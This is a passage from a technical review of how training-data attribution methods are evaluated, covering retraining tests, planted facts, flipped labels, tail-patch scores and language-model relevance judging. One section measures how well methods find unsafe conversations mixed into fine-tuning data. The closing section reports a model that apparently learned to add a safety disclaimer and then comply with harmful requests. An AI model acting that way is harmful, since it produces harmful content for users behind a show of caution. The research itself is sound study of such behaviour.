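These comparisons show that even the best possible scores can have a modest LDS, because the test adds the scores up. But the comparisons are all between formulas fitted to the results of retraining, so they don't show that tensor networks would beat influence functions or TRAK, which use gradients from trained models and need no retraining on subsets.

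A low LDS can mean that the scores are poor, but it can also come from noise, strong interactions or a difference in targets. A method may predict changes close to the full dataset well but changes to half of it badly. Two runs per subset are enough to estimate the noise. A linear datamodel fitted to the same training runs gives a rough ceiling for any method that adds up scores. In the sport and music experiment, 58% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76, so a method that scored 0.70 there would have little room to improve. Estimating this ceiling for individual examples takes far more retraining, because the datamodel needs a weight for each one.

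### Removing the highest-ranked examples

The LDS tests the scores of all the examples in the dataset, but an investigator usually looks at only the few ranked highest. A more direct test is to remove those few, retrain the model, and check whether the behaviour changes.

Bae and colleagues tested attribution scores on 100 test items per dataset that the model had classified correctly under all five seeds. For each item and each method, they removed the examples with the largest positive scores and retrained with three seeds. They tried up to six group sizes, smallest first, and recorded how many items the retrained models got wrong on average. As a control, they removed random examples of the same class as the test item.

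These tests measure how easily removing training examples flips a prediction. If removing 50 examples flips it, the smallest set that would do so has at most 50 examples, and a better method may find a smaller set. If the prediction doesn't change, the method may have chosen the wrong examples, or the prediction may depend on so many that removing a small set would never flip it. The tests can also measure the joint effect of redundant examples if the method ranks all of them near the top.

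The results can differ from LDS results. On CIFAR-10, SOURCE did not have the highest LDS, but it was the best method for finding examples whose removal flipped a prediction. A method can rank the top few examples well without being the best at predicting the effects of training on random halves of the data.

The main drawback is the number of training runs. Each method chooses different examples for each query, so evaluators can't reuse the retrained models across methods or queries. With 100 test items, six group sizes and three seeds, each method takes up to 1,800 runs. The LDS on CIFAR-10 took a total of 2,000 runs for all the methods.

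*LoRIF* ran a smaller test on a larger corpus, all of WikiText-103. It removed the blocks of text that LoRIF or LoGRA ranked highest for each of ten queries, retrained GPT-2 with three seeds, and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives the query text less probability.

| Blocks removed | Rise with LoRIF's choices | Rise with LoGRA's choices | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
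| 128 | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) |
| 1% | 2.87 | 2.77 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
| 10% | 7.87 | 7.63 | 0.24 (−0.06 to 0.58) |
| 25% | 13.11 | 12.71 | 0.40 (0.02 to 0.86) |

Both methods clearly find text that matters, since 128 blocks are only about 0.06% of the corpus. It is much less clear which method is better, since they don't clearly differ at 128 blocks and only the interval for 25% excludes zero. Removing the lowest-ranked blocks gave somewhat clearer results. Perplexity fell, and at the three larger sizes it fell slightly more with LoRIF's choices, with all the intervals excluding zero. Even these intervals are rough, because there were only ten queries.

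Part of the rise in perplexity may come from having less data and less training, rather than from which blocks the methods chose. The researchers kept the number of epochs fixed, so removing a quarter of the data also removed about a quarter of the training steps. They point out that this affects comparisons with the full-data model but not comparisons between the two methods, because both removed the same amount of data and the resulting models trained for equally long. Removing the same amount of data at random, as *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* does, would show how large this part of the rise is.

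The size of the group also affects what the test measures. Removing 128 blocks chosen by LoRIF raised perplexity about 30 times as much per block as removing 25% (58,146 blocks). LoRIF clearly beat LoGRA on the highest-ranked text only at the 25% size, where most of the removed blocks were far from the top of the list. An investigator who plans to read the first ten or twenty results therefore learns little from that comparison about which method to use.

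## Checks that avoid retraining

Evaluators can afford to retrain GPT-2 hundreds of times, but not a model with billions of parameters. For large models they use checks that need only one trained model, or at most a few. These checks differ in what they treat as the right answer:

| Check | What it treats as the right answer |
|---|---|
| Planted facts | The documents that state an invented fact |
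| Corpus splitting | The sentences without which a model fails to learn a fact or construction |
| Corrupted data | The examples that the evaluator spoiled |
| Tail-patch test | The examples that most raise the answer's probability after one more training step |
| Relevance rating | The examples that a language model judges closest to the query |

None of these checks measures leave-one-out influence or the Shapley value, so a method can do well on a check and still estimate both badly.

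### Planted facts

An invented fact cannot appear in pretraining text, so the documents researchers write about it are its only possible source. A good attribution method should rank those documents first. The Bergson library by Quirke and colleagues includes a test of this kind for models that are too large to retrain many times.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* uses planted facts to find out why attribution methods fail. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on two kinds of invented fact. One kind says that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and the other gives arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. The queries use phrasing that appears in no training document about the fact. The researchers stated each fact in N differently worded documents, varying N from 1 to 50. In some datasets they added distractors,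 which copy the format of the queries but describe an irrelevant function. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranks in its top N.

For 50 facts about functions, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors lowered TRAK's recall to nearly zero. On the sorting rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. The keyword formula BM25 did well throughout, because each function has a distinctive name that appears in both the query and the right documents. But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents for a model that had never trained on them.

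The gradient-based methods did badly partly because they average over every token in a document, although only a few tokens carry the fact. They also use the ordinary training loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the correct next token. The gradients of this loss and of the negative log-odds are related by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)]).

At p = 0.99 the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so a token the model has learned well adds almost nothing to the score, even if that token states the fact. The researchers tested two remedies on plain gradient products, with distractors and 50 documents per fact. Recall was 0.01 with the standard scores. It rose to 0.30 when they kept only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens, to 0.35 when they switched to log-odds, and to 1.00 when they did both. Across six methods, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to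 72 percentage points.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) present FakeWiki, a benchmark that makes keyword matching harder. It has 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles, each with five questions. They also wrote paraphrases of each article and "anti-documents", which keep the topic, the names and much of the wording but remove or alter the facts needed for the answers. They trained nine open-weight language models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and their variants, then asked the models each question directly and in four disguised forms, such as inside a role-play. A method succeeds on a response if it ranks the article, or a variant that preserves its facts, in the top ten.

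The table gives average success rates in percent. The middle column uses whichever of 11 text-matching methods did best for each model and type of question.

| Question | Best text matching | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.7 | 77.2 |
| Words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |

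The researchers trained the ranker, a small network, to match responses to their source articles, then tested it on articles held out from that training. The ranker's advantage shows that text matching on direct questions gives too favourable a picture. This does not establish that the ranker measures influence, because the researchers trained it to find the article that supports an answer, regardless of that article's effect on the model. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier warn that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim". An anti-document with an altered fact may strongly affect a model that trains on it, by making the right answer less likely, but the benchmark counts it as a wrong result.

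### Splitting a real corpus

Invented facts are usually simpler than what a model learns in pretraining, and they appear in documents written for the test. Sindlinger and colleagues used real text instead. They trained one GPT-2 model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that have a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which suggests that the removed sentences caused the difference.

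For grammar, they used up to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. For facts, they also used 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They ranked sentences by how much more they influenced a correct test sentence than an incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property:

| Property | Highest share of the top ten, any method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
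| "Which girls ran?" and words such as "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, public-domain corpus | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

BM25 scored 100% on the third row because the word "himself" is easy to match. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the best influence method on all four constructions, and TrackStar was the best on facts.

The check counts a sentence without the property as a miss, even though it may have helped the model. Many of the top-ten sentences without the property were still related to the construction, in the way that "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. These could be errors, or the model could have guessed the answer from how often it had seen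 the name.

Isolating the source of a fact is also hard in real text. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the corpus supported right. For each of these facts, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they found that mentioned both entities, and for rarer entities they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. The reduced model failed on 261 of the 660 facts and still got about 400 right. Total accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points, or about 103 facts, so the reduced model also got about 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. The researchers explain such gains by interference. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model is less likely to give Warsaw as the capital of another country. The gains could also be due to chance, because each model was trained only once and the two training runs used different data orders. If chance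 caused most of the gains, it probably caused a similar number of the 261 losses, and for those facts there may be no removed sentence for an attribution method to find.

### The source of a fact and the effect of a document

Planted-fact tests identify the documents that state what the model learned, while leave-one-out measures what the model would lose without one of them. The two usually give the same answer when only one document states the fact. They differ when several documents state it, as with the two identical sources in the three-source example.

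Suppose 50 of the 1,000 documents in a training set state a fact, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn it equally well. Another document, the format document, never mentions the fact but shows the model how to answer this type of question. The right answer has a probability of 0.9 when the model is trained on all the documents, 0.8 without the format document, and zero if all 50 are removed. Exact leave-one-out influence is therefore 0.1 for the format document and zero for every other document, so the format document ranks first and the rest are tied. If we break the ties at random, the top 50 will contain, on average, only about 5% of the documents that state the fact.

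Exact Shapley values would do much better, with a recall of 98%, because the format document gets about 0.098, each of the 50 gets about 0.016, and the others get zero. A recall test therefore favours a method that shares credit among copies over one that correctly predicts the effect of removing a single document.

Some of the fall in recall between 1 and 50 documents per fact in the Qwen experiment may thus reflect a real fall in each document's influence. The factor 1 − p has a similar effect, since one more step on a well-learned document hardly changes the model. Switching to log-odds removes that factor, so the score matches the effect of a small change in the document's weight less closely. Log-odds could still help predict the effect of removing all the copies together. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested this by removing the highest-ranked documents from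 an older fact-tracing dataset and retraining with eight seeds. At the largest removal size, log-odds increased the resulting drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, log-odds and the ten-token rule together increased it from 30% to 46%.

The method that best finds the examples supporting a fact can also differ from the one that best finds the examples affecting the model's answer. For *DATE-LM*, a benchmark built around practical uses of attribution, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on a dataset with ten supporting examples for each of 285 facts. They compared BM25 with LESS, a gradient-based method designed for choosing fine-tuning data. Recall is the share of supporting examples that a method ranked in its top 50. The last two columns give the share of facts that the model still got right after the researchers removed a method's top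 ten examples and retrained.

| Model | BM25 recall | LESS recall | Still right, BM25's picks removed | Still right, LESS's picks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.780 | 0.174 | 0.493 | 0.367 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.858 | 0.165 | 0.357 | 0.304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.866 | 0.036 | 0.393 | 0.293 |

BM25 found far more of the supporting examples, but removing the examples LESS selected did more damage on all three models. The models may have known many of these facts from pretraining, in which case the supporting examples were not their only source. The comparison would be more convincing with a control that removed random examples, because some of the damage may have come from retraining itself.

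Jiao and colleagues then designed a test in which keywords help less. For each of 20 entities, they replaced the answer with a false one in half of the training examples, for instance changing Italy to Canada. They asked which examples had taught the model its false answers. On Pythia-1B, LESS now had a recall of 0.500 and BM25 had 0.305.

The retraining results for this test are much weaker evidence. The researchers chose questions to which the original model always gave the false answer, removed each method's top ten examples per entity, and retrained. Pythia-1B then gave the false answer 12.4% of the time after LESS's choices were removed and 17.9% after BM25's were. But each entity had about 60 false examples on average, so removing ten should have left most of them in the training data. Much of the fall from 100% is probably retraining noise, since another model trained on the same data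 might not repeat the first one's mistakes. The original model gave false answers to only about 25 questions, so the gap between the two methods is one or two questions.

### Finding flipped labels

In another popular check, the evaluator changes the labels of some training examples, scores all the examples, and sees whether the changed ones rank as the most harmful. This test needs little computation and resembles the real task of cleaning a dataset. Its weakness as a test of attribution is that a wrong label makes an example unusual, and a method can detect unusual examples without measuring their influence on any query.

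In logistic regression, the gradient of an example's loss is its input multiplied by the error in the predicted probability. If the model gives a correct label a probability of 0.95, the error is 0.05. If an evaluator flips that label, the error becomes 0.95 and the gradient is 19 times as long. Influence functions and gradient products both multiply by this gradient, so flipped examples tend to get extreme scores for every query. Sorting the training examples by loss alone would find many of them.

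A method may be able to detect mislabeled examples without a trained model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) flipped 10% of the labels in a dataset of 1,000 examples and computed scores from networks with random parameters. TRAK detected the flipped labels better than chance. Its scores also did better than chance on the LDS, so the gradients of an untrained network evidently contain some information about what training will do. But these networks had learned nothing from the data, so the detection result cannot be evidence that TRAK traced what a particular model had learned.

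A method that fails this check isn't always wrong either. A network can memorise a wrong label without changing its answers to other questions, and the correct influence of that example on those questions is then zero. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) score examples by how much removing them would increase the model's uncertainty about a query. They designed the score to credit examples that resolve uncertainty rather than label noise, so flipped labels are a poor test of it.

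Evaluators can make such checks more demanding by adding harmless examples that resemble the bad ones. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 ordinary ones, then added 66 to 121 conversations in which an assistant refuses an unsafe request. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sets of unsafe data:

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
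|---|---|---|
| LESS, Pythia-1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| Representation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Training on refusals should normally make an unsafe answer less likely, so an accurate attribution method would rank them near the bottom. The methods ranked many refusals near the top, which suggests that their scores reflected the subject and style of the conversations.

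These scores also depend on using held-out unsafe conversations as queries. When the researchers used Pythia-1B's own unsafe answers instead, the area for LESS on one of the three datasets fell from 1.000 to 0.002, no better than a random ranking. They attribute the drop to noisy gradients, but another possible reason is that the planted conversations caused few of the answers. On that dataset's prompts, the model gave fully unsafe answers 38.7% of the time when trained with the unsafe conversations and 33.3% of the time when trained without them. If most of the unsafe answers would have occurred anyway, a method that traced them to other training data may have been correct.

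### Rankings that change with the task

No method did best on every task in *DATE-LM*. LESS was the best attribution method at finding unsafe conversations with Pythia-1B. When Jiao and colleagues used it to choose fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B, it did no better than random selection:

| Selection method | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|
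| Random, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Weighted representation similarity | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

The three random selections scored between 59.4 and 60.9 on MMLU, so many of the gaps between methods could be noise. Gradient similarity and LESS took about 11 times as much computation as random selection. For choosing pretraining data, a classifier that rates how educational a text is had the highest average score at the later of two training stages, 50.63 compared with 50.26 for gradient similarity and 49.83 for random selection.

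Choosing training data requires examples that work well together, and the researchers found that the amount of randomness in the selection could determine whether a method beat random choice. Finding unsafe conversations requires only a good ranking of individual examples. A developer interested in one of these tasks should therefore look at results for that task rather than an average over tasks, which would be hard to interpret.

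### One more training step

The tail-patch test, which Chang and colleagues used to compare TrackStar with BM25, comes closer to measuring an effect. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a faster version, in which the finished model takes one training step on all of a query's top-ranked examples as a single batch, instead of a separate step for each example. The score is the change in the right answer's log-probability, averaged over many queries.

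The test needs a control, because a step on almost any text changes the model a little. *STRIDE* (2026) subtracts the change that random examples produce.

Like the one-step references, the test favours gradient-product methods and gives little credit to examples the model has already learned thoroughly.

Details of the test can reverse the ranking of methods. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) measured the absolute change in probability, so an example that makes the text less likely also counts as influential. Their queries were sentences generated by a small GPT-2-style model trained on Wikipedia. With one example per query, BM25 scored 159.1%, TrackStar 3.9% and random examples 1.6%, whereas Chang and colleagues had found TrackStar ahead of BM25. Generated sentences may repeat training text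 closely, which would help BM25, and the two studies also used different models and versions of TrackStar. On a model trained on literature, random examples scored 42.9%, so absolute changes there are hard to interpret as influence without subtracting the random score. Berdoz and colleagues also compared the methods by retraining, but with only four generated texts.

### From 124 million parameters to 70 billion

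The main argument for using tail-patch scores on large models is that they agree with the LDS on a small one. The *LoRIF* researchers computed both on GPT2-small for several methods, each with various settings. The points lay close to a straight line, except for representation similarity, which deviated most. They conclude that the tail-patch score can stand in for the LDS where retraining is infeasible, and they used it on OLMo-3-7B and on Apertus-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters:

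| Method and setting | Tail-patch score on Apertus-70B |
|---|---|
| LoGRA | 0.177% |
| LoRIF, stronger compression | 0.262% |
| LoRIF, weaker compression | 0.391% |

The agreement on GPT2-small is evidence for tail-patch scores, but many of the points come from closely related methods that differ in how much they compress the gradients. Weaker compression would improve both scores even if the two tests measured rather different things. The exception was representation similarity, the method least like the others. The result therefore supports using tail-patch scores to choose between versions of a gradient-based method, but gives little reason to trust them for comparing gradient-based methods with text matching or representation similarity.

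The GPT2-small experiment covered all of the model's training data, while the Apertus-70B experiment covered only fine-tuning data. The researchers could not reproduce the original training step, which used very large batches, so they tuned the learning rate and batch size by hand, using 48 examples per step for Apertus-70B and 8 for OLMo-3-7B. Such choices can affect which method performs best, as Wei and colleagues found for further training.

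The small-model result makes it plausible that LoRIF is better than LoGRA on Apertus-70B, especially as LoRIF also had the higher LDS on GPT2-small. We can't infer from it what LDS either method would have on Apertus-70B, and both could be close to zero. Measuring both scores on models with, for example, 500 million and 1 billion parameters would show whether the agreement weakens as models grow. Including more methods that don't use gradients would show how far the agreement extends beyond gradient-based methods.

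### Relevance judged by a language model

An investigator eventually reads the examples that a method returns, so evaluators also measure how relevant they look. The *LoRIF* researchers gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, 1,000 queries and the top training example from each method. It rated each example from 1 for completely irrelevant to 5 for nearly identical. They compared the ratings with tail-patch scores on OLMo-3-7B:

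| Method | Average relevance | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.144% |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986% |

Representation similarity found more relevant examples than LoGRA, but their tail-patch score was about a quarter as high. Relevance is clearly a poor substitute for the tail-patch score. The examples from representation similarity may still have mattered in the original training, because the tail-patch test favors gradient-based methods and is biased against well-learned text. The relevance and tail-patch columns also cover different examples, because the judge rated only the top example and the tail-patch step used the top eight.

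Low relevance is just as hard to interpret, because a surprising example can be a mistake or the most useful one to find. LoGRA's top example for a question about a group of matrices was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon Prime password, which looks like a mistake, and the judge gave the lowest rating to 31.7% of LoGRA's choices. But for many sensitive queries, on subjects such as verbal abuse and consumer law, LoRIF and LoGRA both gave the top rank to a conversation in which an assistant notes its safety concerns and then writes a discriminatory monologue. Representation similarity didn't retrieve that conversation for these queries. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying.

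An example with an unusually large gradient could also rank first for many queries without having taught the model any such habit. Checking its rank on unrelated queries, such as arithmetic problems, would help separate the two explanations. Replacing the monologue with a refusal and fine-tuning again, with several seeds, would directly test whether the monologue taught the habit.
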